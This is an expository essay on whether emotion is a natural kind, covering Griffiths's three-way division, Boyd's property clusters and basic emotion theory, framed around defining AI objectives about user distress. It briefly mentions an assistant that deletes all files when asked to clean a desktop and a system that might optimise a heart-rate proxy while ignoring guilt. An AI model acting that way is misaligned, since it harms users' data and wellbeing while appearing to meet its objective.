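# Whether emotion is a natural kind, and how to define AI objectives about human distress and feelings

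## What it means to ask whether emotion is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category whose members are alike enough that findings about some of them hold for the rest. Gold and biological species are common examples. In 1997 the philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in *What Emotions Really Are* that emotion is not a natural kind. He thought the everyday word covers several different psychological states and processes, and that no single theory is likely to explain them all. Philosophers and psychologists still dispute this claim. It matters first to people who study emotion, but also to people who build AI systems, because companies now give these systems objectives that mention users' feelings.

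Suppose a company instructs a conversational AI system to avoid distressing its users, and one user lets the system read her pulse from a watch. One evening she asks for a ghost story. Her heart races, and she says she is enjoying herself. Another evening she types that she feels bad, though her pulse is steady and the mood is gone by morning. On a third occasion she asks whether she treated her brother fairly while their father was dying, and the system gives an honest, unflattering answer. Her pulse does not change and she reports feeling fine, but for weeks she feels guilt that affects how she deals with her brother. If distress is measured by heart rate, the system distressed her only on the first occasion; if by her reports, only on the second; and if by lasting guilt, only on the third.

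If "distress" names one thing, these signs all measure it with varying accuracy, and designers can look for the best one or combine them, as one might average the readings of several thermometers. But if the word covers several things, there may be no common quantity to measure, and a system that learned to keep people's pulses steady could have no effect on their guilt.

An AI system's *objective* is what its makers train, reward or instruct it to bring about or avoid. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about, as heart rate might stand in for distress. OpenAI counts pursuit of the wrong objective among the main risks of AI. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. An instruction about distress is harder because, while that user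 knows what she meant, the people who give this one may not know whether "distress" refers to one state or many. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists as a goal that a model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to "mental or emotional distress", and describes a procedure that starts by mapping types of harm and then measures them. The word also appears in test results. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to sources of help.

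### From a sample to the rest

Griffiths, in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, defines natural kinds as categories that allow reliable extrapolation from a sample to the whole category or, more simply, as categories about which scientists can make discoveries. In the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term, a correlation between properties is *projectible* if one can reliably extend it from the observed members of a category to the unobserved ones. For example, a zoologist who dissects a few wolves learns about the anatomy of wolves generally. But studying thirty round green objects reveals little about the next one because, as Khalidi points out in *Natural Kinds* (2024), the category includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have little else in common.

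Categories can be more or less natural in this sense. Griffiths calls a category minimally natural if it allows better than chance predictions about the properties of its members, and he grants that very many categories meet this standard. A good scientific category supports very reliable predictions about a wide range of properties. Griffiths denies that emotion meets this higher standard. It would do so only if findings about some emotions applied to the others in enough respects, and reliably enough, to put emotion on a level with species in biology or the better-established disease categories in medicine. Showing that all emotions have something in common is therefore not enough to refute him, as *Emotions and Natural Kinds*, an online post by his co-author Andrea Scarantino, explicitly says.

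A category can also be natural for one science and useless to another. Domestic pets are a poor category for anyone studying anatomy, physiology or behaviour, since studying a goldfish reveals very little about a spaniel. They might be a good category for theories of domestication or the social psychology of how people treat animals. The dispute over emotion concerns psychology and neuroscience, so resolving it would not determine whether the category is useful in other fields.

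### Essences and clusters

Gold has what philosophers call an essence, a property that all gold shares, that nothing else has, and that makes it gold. This property is atomic number 79, the number of protons in the nucleus. Kinds with such essences have sharp boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example of chlorine, which has 17 protons, and argon, which has 18. No atom can fall between them. If every natural kind needed an essence like this, emotion would not be a natural kind, but neither would most categories in biology. Any bird book shows how much members of one species vary, and Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, note that evolutionary theory should lead us to expect this variation.

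Philosophers of biology and psychology therefore mostly follow Richard Boyd, who replaced the essence with a *homeostatic property cluster*. On this account, the members of a kind tend to share a set of properties, though any one member may lack some of them, and a causal mechanism keeps the properties together. This mechanism justifies generalizing from a sample to the whole kind. A zoologist can expect other wolves to have the same properties as the ones she has examined if the same cause is at work in both. In a species, the mechanism is largely heredity. For fear to be this sort of kind, something would have to hold together its typical causes, bodily changes, expressions, feelings and behaviour, whether an inherited brain circuit or something that people acquire. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) insisted that investigators have to discover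 which properties belong to a cluster, because this depends on the causal structure of the world rather than on convention.

Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, observes that Boyd's account requires a "large" number of shared properties without saying how large. Researchers can also describe both properties and mechanisms coarsely or finely, and what looks like one mechanism in a coarse description may be several in a finer one. Two people could therefore agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether emotion is a kind. Taylor proposes looking at which categories successful predictions rely on, and uses experiments on lambs as an example. The general idea that animals with emotions appraise their situation, that is, evaluate what it means for them, predicts only that they will react somehow. An appraisal of *suddenness* predicts a startle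 and a faster heartbeat, while an appraisal of *novelty* predicts that the animal will turn to look and that its heart rate will vary. The experiments test and confirm these narrower predictions, with the general idea as a background assumption. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether emotion as a whole is a natural kind. One line of animal research is weak support for that conclusion, but it does show how the question could be tested.

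### Kinds that people make

Griffiths and Boyd allow natural kinds to depend on human activity, although the word "natural" suggests otherwise and some philosophers use it to exclude such kinds. Feudal economies exist only because of human institutions, yet they can form a natural kind in sociology if reliable generalisations hold about their political structure, income inequality and average life expectancy. Similarly, marriage is a matter of convention, but Khalidi notes that in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment.

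The philosopher Ian Hacking objected to treating social categories as natural kinds. When experts classify people, those people may come to see themselves and behave differently, so the category's boundaries depend partly on the classifying. Boyd agreed that social kinds differ from other kinds in important ways, but held that anyone who wants to explain or predict with them must still find out what their members share rather than stipulate it.

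Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading critic of the idea that emotions are natural kinds, takes that idea to mean that they are "biological categories imposed by nature". Even if that claim is false and people construct each episode of anger out of learned concepts, anger could still be a natural kind in Griffiths's sense, as long as the episodes were similar enough to one another. Griffiths's 2003 paper *Emotions as Natural and Normative Kinds* proposed the term "investigative kinds" to avoid the misleading associations of "natural kinds", but he and Scarantino were using the older term again in 2011.

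### Why a clear definition does not settle it

Griffiths suspected that many of his critics had confused whether emotion is a natural kind with whether the word can be defined. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum accused him of using "emotion" loosely to show that it covers a jumble, while telling others not to trust loose usage. He replied that looseness is irrelevant, since even an exactly defined category may not be a kind. Aristotelian astronomers could define *superlunary objects* exactly, as everything beyond the orbit of the moon, but after Galileo, astronomers came to see that these objects do not form a kind. Conversely, a kind may lack a stable definition. Griffiths remarks that the more clearly biologists have defined "gene", the more quickly new findings have refuted the definition, yet research on genes has been enormously productive.

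Vitamins are perhaps the closest parallel to Griffiths's view of emotion. They are a varied group of chemicals with varied roles in the body, though scientists once took them to be a single chemical family, "vital amines". They are alike in that humans cannot make them, or, as with vitamin D, can make them only in favourable conditions. One can therefore define "vitamin", and each individual vitamin is a natural kind, but there is little to discover about vitamins in general. For Griffiths, the best way to explain what a vitamin is would be to describe the main ones and how they differ. A health ministry can still sensibly aim to prevent vitamin deficiency, but it would need separate tests for separate vitamins, and it would learn little about rickets from a survey of scurvy.

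### Jade and partial reference

People have long used the word "jade" for two minerals as if they were one. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium. Philosophers say that "jade" *partially refers* to each. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal that Hartry Field made in 1973 about the word "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it.

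The trouble with such words shows up in extrapolation. Someone who weighs and measures twenty pieces of jadeite and announces the density of jade will be wrong about nephrite, which is lighter. Geologists have to explain the origins of the two minerals separately, and predict separately how much of each an unexplored deposit holds. (Whether a sentence such as "jade contains sodium" is true, when it fits one of the minerals and not the other, is a further problem that calls for rules of its own.)

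In Griffiths's view, "emotion" refers partially to several kinds of state. He writes that there is really no such thing as emotion, but he means this only in the sense that there is no such thing as jade. Scarantino and Griffiths contrast this with phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Lavoisier showed that it did not exist, so the word referred to nothing, whereas people who say they are angry or guilty are referring to something.

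Griffiths does not want to abolish every word that covers a mixture of different things. John Doris, a philosopher who reviewed his book, objected that the same reasoning would count against "game" and "cancer". Griffiths saw no reason to stop talking about games, even though they differ from one another, but he thought cancer was a different case. If the word hypothetically turned out to cover two distinct disorders of the cell, doctors would need to know, and patients probably would too, since treatment and prognosis would almost certainly differ. Distress as the objective of an AI system looks more like cancer than like games in this respect, because the designers have to predict what will cause it and what will relieve it.

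### "Emotion", emotion and anger

Whether emotion in general is a natural kind is a separate question from whether the word "emotion" has a definition and from whether a particular emotion, such as anger or fear, is a natural kind.

A 1981 review covered more than 100 definitions of emotion, and none has become generally accepted. Scarantino and Griffiths think this is most likely because people apply everyday emotion words to episodes that resemble a typical script. The script for anger might include a slight, a pounding heart, an unpleasant feeling, clenched fists and an urge to attack, and an episode counts as anger if it is similar enough. Describing these scripts shows how people sort their experiences, but not which of those experiences have a common mechanism.

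Particular emotions could be natural kinds even if emotion in general is not. Khalidi compares memory, which may not be a kind even if memory for events and memory for facts both are. Griffiths, however, thinks that anger and love each probably include more than one kind. In a passage quoted in *Emotions and Natural Kinds*, he and Scarantino argue that some episodes of anger, disgust or surprise may be affect programs, meaning fast, automatic and coordinated responses of face, body and attention, while other episodes with the same names need a different theory. They think the same of guilt, shame and embarrassment. If they are right, a designer who replaced "avoid distress" with "avoid fear, sadness and guilt" might find that each of these terms also covers more than one kind of state.

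Any measure of these states needs what psychologists call construct validity, which means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Khalidi explains the difficulty with the example of intelligence. If researchers define intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure, the tests cannot be wrong, but the claim that they measure intelligence is empty. To judge the tests, researchers need some other way to identify intelligence, so it must have properties that the tests do not record. A proxy for distress raises the same problem. If the makers of the imagined system defined distress as a raised pulse, nothing that happened to the woman who felt guilty about her brother could show that they were wrong. If they don't define it that way, they must find out what else tends to accompany a raised pulse, in which people and situations, and whether a pattern they find in one group of users holds for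 the next.

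## Griffiths's argument that emotion is several kinds, and attempts to reunify it

In *What Emotions Really Are*, Griffiths sorted the states that people call emotions into three groups: affect programs, complex emotions and socially sustained pretences. He argued that different mechanisms produce the three groups, so that what psychologists learn about one is a poor guide to the others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes the variety of these states as a central difficulty for any theory of emotion. Several philosophers and scientists have nevertheless tried to show that something unites these states.

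### Affect programs

Griffiths illustrates affect program anger with a man who is poked sharply in the back while queuing outside a nightclub. The man spins round with a threatening expression, his body prepares for a fight, and he attends only to the person behind him. He then sees that a young woman has tripped against him and is smiling apologetically. If the episode ends there, Griffiths counts it as a pure case of affect program anger.

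Griffiths took the idea of affect programs largely from the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose research belongs to a tradition that Darwin began. In an affect program, the face, voice, muscles, hormones and autonomic nervous system (which controls heart rate and sweating, among other things) change together. Griffiths recognised affect programs for surprise, fear, anger, disgust, sadness and joy. Murphy and Stich, in *Griffiths, Elimination & Psychopathology*, a review of the book, explain that people in all cultures respond similarly to what frightens them, although different things frighten them.

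An affect program starts early in perception, before the person has worked out what is happening, and most of the person's beliefs don't influence it. Psychologists call this isolation *informational encapsulation*. In Griffiths's example, knowing that a cockroach in a drink is completely sterile does not remove the disgust. Learning affects the triggers, but some are easier to learn than others. Isaac Wiegman's *Emotional Appraisal is not Memory* describes research in which people associated electric shocks with pictures of snakes and spiders more easily than with pictures of houses or flowers. Speed and isolation lead to false alarms like the one in the queue, but a slower response that took everything into account might come too late in a real attack.

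### Complex emotions

Griffiths's contrasting example is a marriage that both partners are slowly ruining with fault-finding and put-downs. Neither intended this, and one spouse's occasional efforts to behave better have not stopped it. One day this spouse reflects on how the relationship seems bound to fail, and feels deep guilt and self-loathing. The trigger is a train of thought about years of married life, not a sudden sight or touch.

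Guilt, shame, loyalty and sexual jealousy belong to this group. Griffiths first called them "higher cognitive emotions" but came to regret the name because it suggested that he had a theory of them. He now prefers "complex emotions". He thinks the economist Robert Frank has explained part of how they work. In Frank's view, emotions that seem irrational in the short term can serve a person's interests in the long term. Loyalty, for example, can keep people cooperating when each could gain immediately by cheating.

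Complex emotions respond to a wider range of information than affect programs do, including the person's own thoughts. They also last longer, lack a standard set of bodily changes and are part of planning. Griffiths imagines a woman whose guilt affects a long negotiation with her husband and their lawyers. Her guilt is arguably part of her thinking as she decides which demands to accept and which to resist.

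He also used the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who becomes jealous because Iago talks him into suspecting his wife, Desdemona, of an affair with Cassio. In a passage quoted by Murphy and Stich, Griffiths argues that this could not have triggered an affect program, and that Othello would have had to find the couple in bed, or at least see the handkerchief that Iago uses as evidence. The example is weak because, as Wiegman points out, Griffiths wrote in 2013 that sophisticated thinking uncontroversially does trigger affect programs at times. If so, Iago's hints could have triggered one, and the way the jealousy began does not show what kind of state it was. Its persistence and its place in Othello's plans are better evidence that it was not an affect program.

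### Socially sustained pretences

Amok is a violent frenzy found in some South-East Asian cultures. Griffiths thinks a person who runs amok is unconsciously playing a role that his society makes available. Murphy and Stich explain this by comparing it with the social role of a member of parliament, which is lasting and open, since everyone agrees that an MP is simply someone whom others treat in certain ways. The role of the man who runs amok is brief and hidden. People excuse behaviour in him that they would otherwise punish, because they think of emotions as things that happen to a person. If they admitted that he was playing a role, the excuse would no longer work.

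The psychologist James Averill proposed that emotions in general are "transitory social roles", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*. Griffiths applies this kind of explanation to only some emotions. He suggests that it might also fit people who lose their jobs, go on a killing spree and then attempt suicide. They may be out of control and yet following a script they have absorbed from news reports and fiction.

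"Pretence" does not imply conscious faking here, and Griffiths describes the analysis as tentative. His argument that emotion is not a single kind is based mainly on affect programs and complex emotions, so a reader who thinks amok is simply extreme rage can still accept that argument.

### Why findings do not carry over

Griffiths's main argument relies on Boyd's account of natural kinds. Research on affect programs has found that, as a group, they are quick, short, similar across cultures and hard to influence by reasoning. These findings do not hold for the guilt in the failing marriage, which is what we would expect if different mechanisms produce guilt of this sort and the anger in the queue. A psychologist who had studied only cases like the nightclub would wrongly predict that the guilt would pass in moments and show clearly in the face.

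Scientists could try to keep the word "emotion" by restricting it to affect programs or to complex emotions. In Murphy and Stich's reconstruction, Griffiths finds the case for one restriction no better than the case for the other. Because the two do not form a single kind, he concludes that the word partially refers to each, as "jade" does to two different minerals, and that psychology needs at least two concepts to replace it. Murphy and Stich suspect that he does not consider restricting the word to pretences because they are peculiar to certain societies, whereas he thinks a proper psychological category should apply across the human species.

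Charland (2002), in *The Natural Kind Status of Emotion*, reads Griffiths differently, as reserving the word "emotion" for affect programs. That does not fit what Griffiths later wrote. He said that identifying emotions with affect-program processing would change the everyday concept by stipulation, and he wanted to leave room for emotions that do not involve affect programs. He also left open whether complex emotions divide into types such as guilt and shame, or vary continuously along several dimensions.

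Differences alone do not prove Griffiths's case. Bats and whales differ greatly, yet both are mammals, and much of what zoologists learn about the lungs of one holds for the other. If the anger in the queue and the guilt in the marriage had as much in common beneath the surface, emotion could be a natural kind despite their differences.

### Common descent and common function

Griffiths's separate argument about particular emotions, such as fear, depends on a distinction biologists make between two sorts of similarity. Traits are *homologous* if they descend from the same trait in a common ancestor, as human and horse hips do. They are *analogous* if they are alike because natural selection has adapted them to the same task. Bat and bird wings, for example, have similar aerodynamic properties but radically different internal structures.

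Homology is a better guide than analogy to how a trait works. Human fear and chimpanzee fear are homologous, so the brain structures involved are probably very similar, even though humans and chimpanzees face different dangers. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux based his widely accepted account of fear in the human brain largely on studies of rats. Fear in an octopus would be only analogous to fear in a rat, so knowing how a rat's brain detects danger would help little in predicting how an octopus's brain does.

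Closer study tends to weaken similarities due to common function and strengthen those due to common descent. A chimpanzee's threat display looks very unlike human anger, but the similarity appears when one examines which muscles move and in what order. Murphy and Stich also imagine a population of rabbit-like animals that splits into two species. One uses its large ears to keep cool and the other to hear better, but studying the structure of the ear in one species would still teach us about the other.

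Classifying traits by descent also doesn't require knowing what they originally evolved to do, which is hard to establish for psychological traits because they leave no fossils. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Darwin's example of the gaps between the skull bones of newborn mammals. These gaps make birth easier, but that doesn't show they evolved for it, because young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too.

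According to Griffiths, the everyday category of fear mixes the two sorts of similarity. Some episodes are affect programs, which humans share with other animals by descent. Others are complex emotions, such as (to take a new example) weeks of worry about a medical diagnosis. What they have in common is that they are responses to danger, and this is a similarity of function. Psychologists and neuroscientists want to find mechanisms, so he thinks that a category covering every response to danger would serve them less well than one based on descent. Murphy and Stich regard this argument as more speculative than the one about emotion in general, because it is a bet on how psychology will develop. (They also describe a third argument, modelled on pain, in which the computation behind an emotion comes apart from the brain chemistry that carries it out.)

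The argument is persuasive for rats and octopuses. It is weaker for two kinds of fear in one person, because worry about a diagnosis might be an extension of the inherited response rather than a separate solution to the same problem. Charland suggests that complex emotions may be "partial homologies" of basic ones. If so, they would share part of their mechanism, and some findings about one kind would hold for the other.

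### What Griffiths wants to eliminate

Griffiths called his position "eliminativism", a term philosophers already used for a more radical idea. Other eliminativists had argued that common sense is badly mistaken about how the mind works, and that beliefs and desires therefore do not exist. Critics replied that the conclusion does not follow, since ancient astronomers were wildly wrong about stars and yet stars exist. Murphy and Stich point out that Griffiths's claim is largely independent of that debate. Griffiths accepts that people have emotions, and proposes that scientific psychology should replace the concept of emotion with several others.

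This proposal seems to require an account of when a new concept is a revision of the old one and when it is a replacement. Murphy and Stich consider Griffiths's account the least successful and most obscure part of the book. They also think little depends on it, because his important claim is a prediction that scientific theories of emotion will draw boundaries that common sense does not. If they do, it hardly matters whether scientists keep the word "emotion" for one of the new categories.

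Murphy and Stich extend the argument to mental illness. Clinicians can diagnose depression from a pattern of pessimistic, self-critical thoughts, or from behaviour such as disturbed sleep and slowed movement. Rats and chimpanzees show much of this behaviour, and primates that lose contests for dominance have reduced serotonin, as many depressed people do. It is hard to believe that these animals also criticise themselves. Panic disorder raises the same problem. Apes can have the racing heart and laboured breathing, but in one influential theory the disorder consists in misinterpreting such sensations as signs of approaching death or madness. Clinicians have treated panic disorder as a distinct condition since 1959, so if Murphy and Stich are right, scientific concepts can also be mixtures. They expect the concept of "mental disorder" to survive anyway because it serves practical and moral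 purposes. Griffiths's critics say something similar when they call emotions normative kinds.

### Blends and elaborations

The simplest way to reunify emotion is to treat complex emotions as mixtures of basic ones. The psychologist Robert Plutchik held that anger and disgust mix to form contempt, and that fear and sadness form despair. If all complex emotions were mixtures like these, scientists could explain them with a short list of basic emotions.

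Griffiths answers that the situations that provoke jealousy and moral indignation differ in more than how much anger, loss and unpleasantness they involve. Recognising them takes a more sophisticated evaluation than adding basic evaluations together could produce. Some complex emotions are also continuing processes that last longer than basic emotions. The divorcing woman's guilt influences her decisions throughout the meeting, so it is more than a tendency to have moments of sadness and fear. Griffiths also denies that all complex emotions show on the face as blends of the basic expressions. His points about duration and planning are enough to refute the view that complex emotions are simple mixtures of basic ones.

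The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that complex emotions are elaborations of basic ones, using the same evolutionarily old brain structures plus areas of the cortex involved in thought. The philosopher Jesse Prinz compared complex emotions to cocktails and basic emotions to the spirits in them. Every complex emotion contains a basic one, which provides the motivation, and the other ingredients distinguish it from other complex emotions.

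Prinz later defended a unified theory in his book *Gut Reactions*, arguing that emotions are perceptions of bodily states. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it was unusual to treat emotion as a natural kind while denying that emotions require thoughts, because philosophers who denied the latter had tended to deny the former too. Pineda explains that Prinz still thinks emotions essentially involve appraisals of their objects, but holds that these appraisals are embodied.

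Another philosopher, Simon Blackburn, argued that Damasio had refuted Griffiths. He reasoned that if even sophisticated decisions depend on the brain structures behind basic emotions, it makes no sense to separate the two. Griffiths replied that they do separate. People with phobias fear things they judge to be safe, and in some experiments people respond emotionally to a stimulus before they have fully recognised it.

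This reply shows that basic emotions can occur without complex ones. Damasio and Prinz can accept that, because their claim is that complex emotions always contain basic ones. Griffiths has less to say against this claim. He mentions evolutionary psychologists who consider all emotions equally basic. Two of them, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, describe sexual jealousy as an adaptation in its own right, with effects that range from preparing the body for violence to making the person re-examine the past. Griffiths also mentions people with flattened affect, who seem able to evaluate situations but lack the usual bodily response. Damasio could answer that these people make judgements without having emotions. Griffiths says only that scientists should not rule out complex emotions that contain no basic ones.

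Even if every complex emotion contains a basic one, the basic emotion might explain only some of the complex emotion's features. Someone who knows whisky can predict that a whisky cocktail will intoxicate, but not how it will taste. Similarly, an affect program within guilt might explain why guilt is unpleasant and moves people to act, while other processes determine what triggers guilt, how long it lasts and how it affects planning. So although Griffiths has not refuted the elaboration view, it could be true without emotion being a natural kind in his sense.

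Wiegman challenges the division on different grounds, concerning how emotions are triggered. Griffiths had assumed that each affect program relies on something like its own memory of threatening sights and sounds, which conscious thought cannot update. Wiegman uses a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge to argue that triggering is more flexible. They taught rats that one lever and sound signalled a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, and that a different lever and sound signalled sugar. The rats learned to avoid the salt lever and approach the sugar lever. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that sharply lowered their salt levels, and presented the salt lever again without any water. The rats immediately approached it as eagerly as they had approached the sugar lever.

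The rats had no chance to learn by trial that the lever had become attractive. Wiegman infers that they had learned what the lever predicted, and that their response depended on how much they valued that outcome at the time. If fear works in the same way, any cue that a person can recognise as a sign of danger might trigger basic fear, even if recognising it takes complex thought. Wiegman's example is a passenger who has learned that a shaking cabin can mean the plane is unsafe. This weakens Griffiths's argument from triggers, but not his argument from duration and planning, which an experiment on rats' appetite for salt cannot test. Wiegman also allows that shame and pride may be exceptions.

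Hufendiek, in *Embodied Emotions*, rejects the division and describes all emotions as embodied, action-oriented representations. Griffiths uses similar terms, but only for the automatic evaluations behind affect programs. The nightclub case illustrates why. The man in the queue registers the poke and prepares to fight in a single process, whereas the divorcing woman can feel guilty and still have to work out what to do about it.

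### Affective systems and "emoters"

Charland looked for the natural kind in a type of animal. He calls animals whose behaviour is governed by emotion *emoters*, and counts humans among them. His main evidence comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified several emotional systems in the brains of mammals. Charland lists them as seeking, rage, joy, distress, care, lust and play. Each has circuits of its own, but according to Panksepp they share these features:

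- their circuits are genetically determined and respond to major challenges in the animal's life;
- they organise behaviour together with changes in hormones and the autonomic nervous system;
- they alter the sensitivity of the senses that matter for that behaviour;
- they stay active after the event that set them off;
- through learning, neutral stimuli can come to activate them;
- they interact in both directions with decision making and consciousness;
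- they generate feelings.

A system can lack one of these features and still belong to the kind, as Boyd's account allows. Charland argues that mammals share the features because they inherited them, so the kind rests on homology, as Griffiths requires. LeDoux denied that the brain contains any single system for emotion. Charland replies that Panksepp agrees with LeDoux on this, but that several systems can belong to one kind if they are organised in the same way.

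Griffiths responded to an earlier version of Charland's argument by objecting that a category of all felt, affective processes would be far too broad, since it would include hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure. Damasio even counts people's constant awareness of their own bodies as emotion, though he acknowledges that this departs from the usual list. Panksepp at first separates hunger, thirst and disgust from emotions, but warns that the distinction will become less defensible. Griffiths compares the situation to chemistry. All chemical substances consist of atoms and their bonds, but chemists made progress by distinguishing elements, compounds, mixtures and alloys. A theory of chemical substances in general would not have helped them much.

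This objection succeeds against a category defined by feeling alone. It is weaker against one defined by all of Panksepp's features, since pain or thirst might lack several of them. But Charland says his argument for this narrower category applies only to basic emotions, and that it is probably too early to tell whether complex emotions belong with them. Panksepp thought complex emotions might reflect newer functions of the higher brain. Griffiths is sympathetic to the idea that basic emotions share a distinctive form of processing, so he and Charland nearly agree on this point.

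Charland gives two further reasons for provisionally including complex emotions. The first is that all emotions represent the world affectively, which he explains as evaluation or appraisal, but he needs an argument that they all evaluate things in the same way. The second is that researchers need the general term "emotion" to state their hypotheses, but a general term, such as "vitamin", can be useful without naming a natural kind.

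Jordan Taylor (2018), in *Actually Embodied Emotions*, concludes that emotion is a natural kind but that particular emotions such as anger and fear are not. (He is not the Taylor who finds the question indeterminate.) He defines emotions as affective states with bodily causes, which inform an animal of how it might respond to its surroundings. On his theory, a very wide range of species have emotions, and his category too differs somewhat from the everyday one.

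### Shared evaluations

The nightclub anger and a long resentment between spouses feel different and last for different lengths of time, but both could be reactions to an offence. *Appraisal theories* start from this possibility and explain emotions by how a person evaluates a situation. If two people lose their jobs on the same day, one may be angry and the other joyful because the loss means different things to them. The psychologist Richard Lazarus proposed six dimensions of evaluation and summarised each emotion in a theme. The theme is a demeaning offence against oneself or one's own for anger, an irrevocable loss for sadness, and having broken a moral rule for guilt.

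The philosopher Martha Nussbaum adopted much of this theory. She argues that all emotions are one kind because they are all intelligent responses to the perception of value. In her view, animals and infants have emotions too, because evaluations can be vague and need not be expressible in words. Her proposal is attractive because it covers both affect programs and complex emotions and explains why people group them together.

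Griffiths replies that the same description can apply to very different processes. Psychologists who tested appraisal theories found that people's emotions do not reliably follow their conscious evaluations. To make the theories fit, they had to count automatic processes as evaluations too. Griffiths's example is a footballer who turns angrily on an opponent for grabbing his shirt and making him lose the ball. One can say that the player's brain has registered a demeaning offence, but this process differs from a judgement. It has no access to most of what the player knows, and he cannot inspect how it works. It follows rules of thumb that would be poor reasoning in a judgement, such as inferring a demeaning offence from a sharp poke in the back. It also includes the preparation to act, which a judgement does not.

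Griffiths concludes that appraisal theories describe what situations mean for people and animals, but not the psychological processes by which they respond. He calls such theories ecological. This is his most successful reply, because it accepts what appraisal theorists have found and explains why those findings do not unify the mechanisms. The difference matters in practice, because two emotions can both involve an evaluation even though correcting a belief is a promising way to change only one of them. Telling someone with a phobia that the spider is harmless may have no effect on the fear, while a person who feels guilty about hurting a friend might feel better at once on learning that the friend was never hurt.

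Appraisal theories can still support useful predictions. If people in many different circumstances become angry at offences, we can predict that an offence will cause anger without knowing how the brain produces it. But to show that emotion is a natural kind for psychology, Nussbaum would need to show that emotions with shared evaluations also share other properties.

### Emotions defined by what they do

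Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, propose to identify emotions by their causes and effects. They imagine alien scientists who have no concept of conscious experience and try to explain how people and animals behave. Reflexes would be easy to explain, because one stimulus produces one response. To explain more complex behaviour, the aliens would have to suppose that animals have internal states, and Adolphs and Andler think one class of these would roughly correspond to emotions.

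This class lies between reflexes and deliberate action. A reflex has a fixed input, a fixed output and a brief duration, while deliberation has no set limits on any of them. Emotions are "semiflexible", meaning that they respond to a limited range of inputs, which learning widens, and lead to a limited range of behaviour over a limited time. For example, an animal afraid of a predator is motivated to get away, but whether it turns left or right depends on the ground and the obstacles.

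Adolphs and Andler set feelings aside for practical reasons. Pain and hunger also feel good or bad and motivate behaviour, so feelings alone do not separate emotions from other states, and infants and animals cannot describe their feelings. Under their approach, very different brains, or even robots, could have the same emotion. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* uses a functional definition of this kind to discuss animals whose nervous systems are very unlike those of mammals.

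In Griffiths's terms, a category that could include octopuses and robots is based on analogy. Adolphs and Andler could accept this, because they treat an emotion's role and its mechanism as separate levels of description and expect the mechanism to vary. They could be right that emotion is a useful category for explaining behaviour. But Griffiths's claim was about psychological and neural mechanisms, and the functional approach gives him no reason to abandon it.

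In a comment on Adolphs and Andler, Griffiths's co-author Andrea Scarantino argues that they define the function of an emotion inconsistently, sometimes by what it does now and sometimes by the history that explains why animals have it. This leads them to say that an exact physical copy of a person would at first have no emotions, because it would have no history, even though it would behave just as the person does. Scarantino also objects that their list of typical features, such as being pleasant or unpleasant, lasting from seconds to minutes and affecting the whole organism, repeats common-sense beliefs about emotions. He considers the everyday category too varied for such a list to support a scientific theory.

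Adolphs and Andler also make large concessions. They think no one yet knows how to classify particular emotions, and they note that detailed functional models tend to divide them. Models of fear separate anxiety, fear and panic, and models of disgust separate reactions to food, to people and to immoral acts. They also doubt that awe at a piece of music is an emotion if it lacks the features on their list. The spouse's guilt over the failing marriage is another difficult case, because it can last far longer than minutes and comes from the kind of reflection they contrast with emotion. They could loosen the limits on time and flexibility to include it, but they use those limits to distinguish emotions from deliberate thought.

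## Basic emotion theory

Griffiths took his account of affect programs largely from *basic emotion theory*, the view that a small number of emotions are evolved responses, each with its own characteristic signs. Paul Ekman, the theory's best-known defender, at first believed that cultures teach people what facial expressions mean, and that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences among emotions. Then he and others found evidence that people in very different cultures interpret certain expressions in the same way. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) writes that these findings forced him to give up both beliefs.

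Ekman found a better framework in the work of two predecessors. Charles Darwin had argued in 1872 that emotional expressions are products of evolution, and he cited similar expressions in other animals as crucial evidence. In the 1960s the psychologist Silvan Tomkins made Darwin's approach part of a general theory of affects. Tomkins's work also led the psychologist Carroll Izard to look for universal expressions, independently of Ekman.

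### What makes an emotion basic

Ekman uses "basic" to make two claims about emotions such as fear and anger. They are separate states that differ in important ways, and evolution shaped them because they helped our ancestors deal with "fundamental life-tasks", such as escaping danger or coping with loss. One could accept the first claim and reject the second. In 1924 Floyd Allport suggested that all infants make the same face when they spit out bad-tasting food, and later make it at anything offensive. The expression of disgust would then be universal even though each person had learned it. Ekman replies that smiles and sad faces are much harder to explain in this way.

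In 1992 he listed nine characteristics of basic emotions. Three of them distinguish one emotion from another: a universal signal such as a facial expression, a pattern of bodily changes, and a typical kind of triggering event. In anger, for example, blood flows to the hands, which would help in a fight. The other six are that related expressions occur in other primates, that an emotion's responses occur together, and that emotions start quickly, last briefly, follow an automatic appraisal and come unbidden.

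The claim about duration is the hardest to reconcile with what people say about their emotions. Ekman thinks emotions usually last for seconds, but in questionnaires people report emotions that last for hours. When people told him they had felt an emotion for 15 or 20 minutes, he checked video recordings and saw them express it repeatedly, so he inferred that they had added together a series of short episodes. He had no recordings of their bodily responses, so he could not tell whether those also came and went. The Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Emotions* gives a looser usual limit of an hour.

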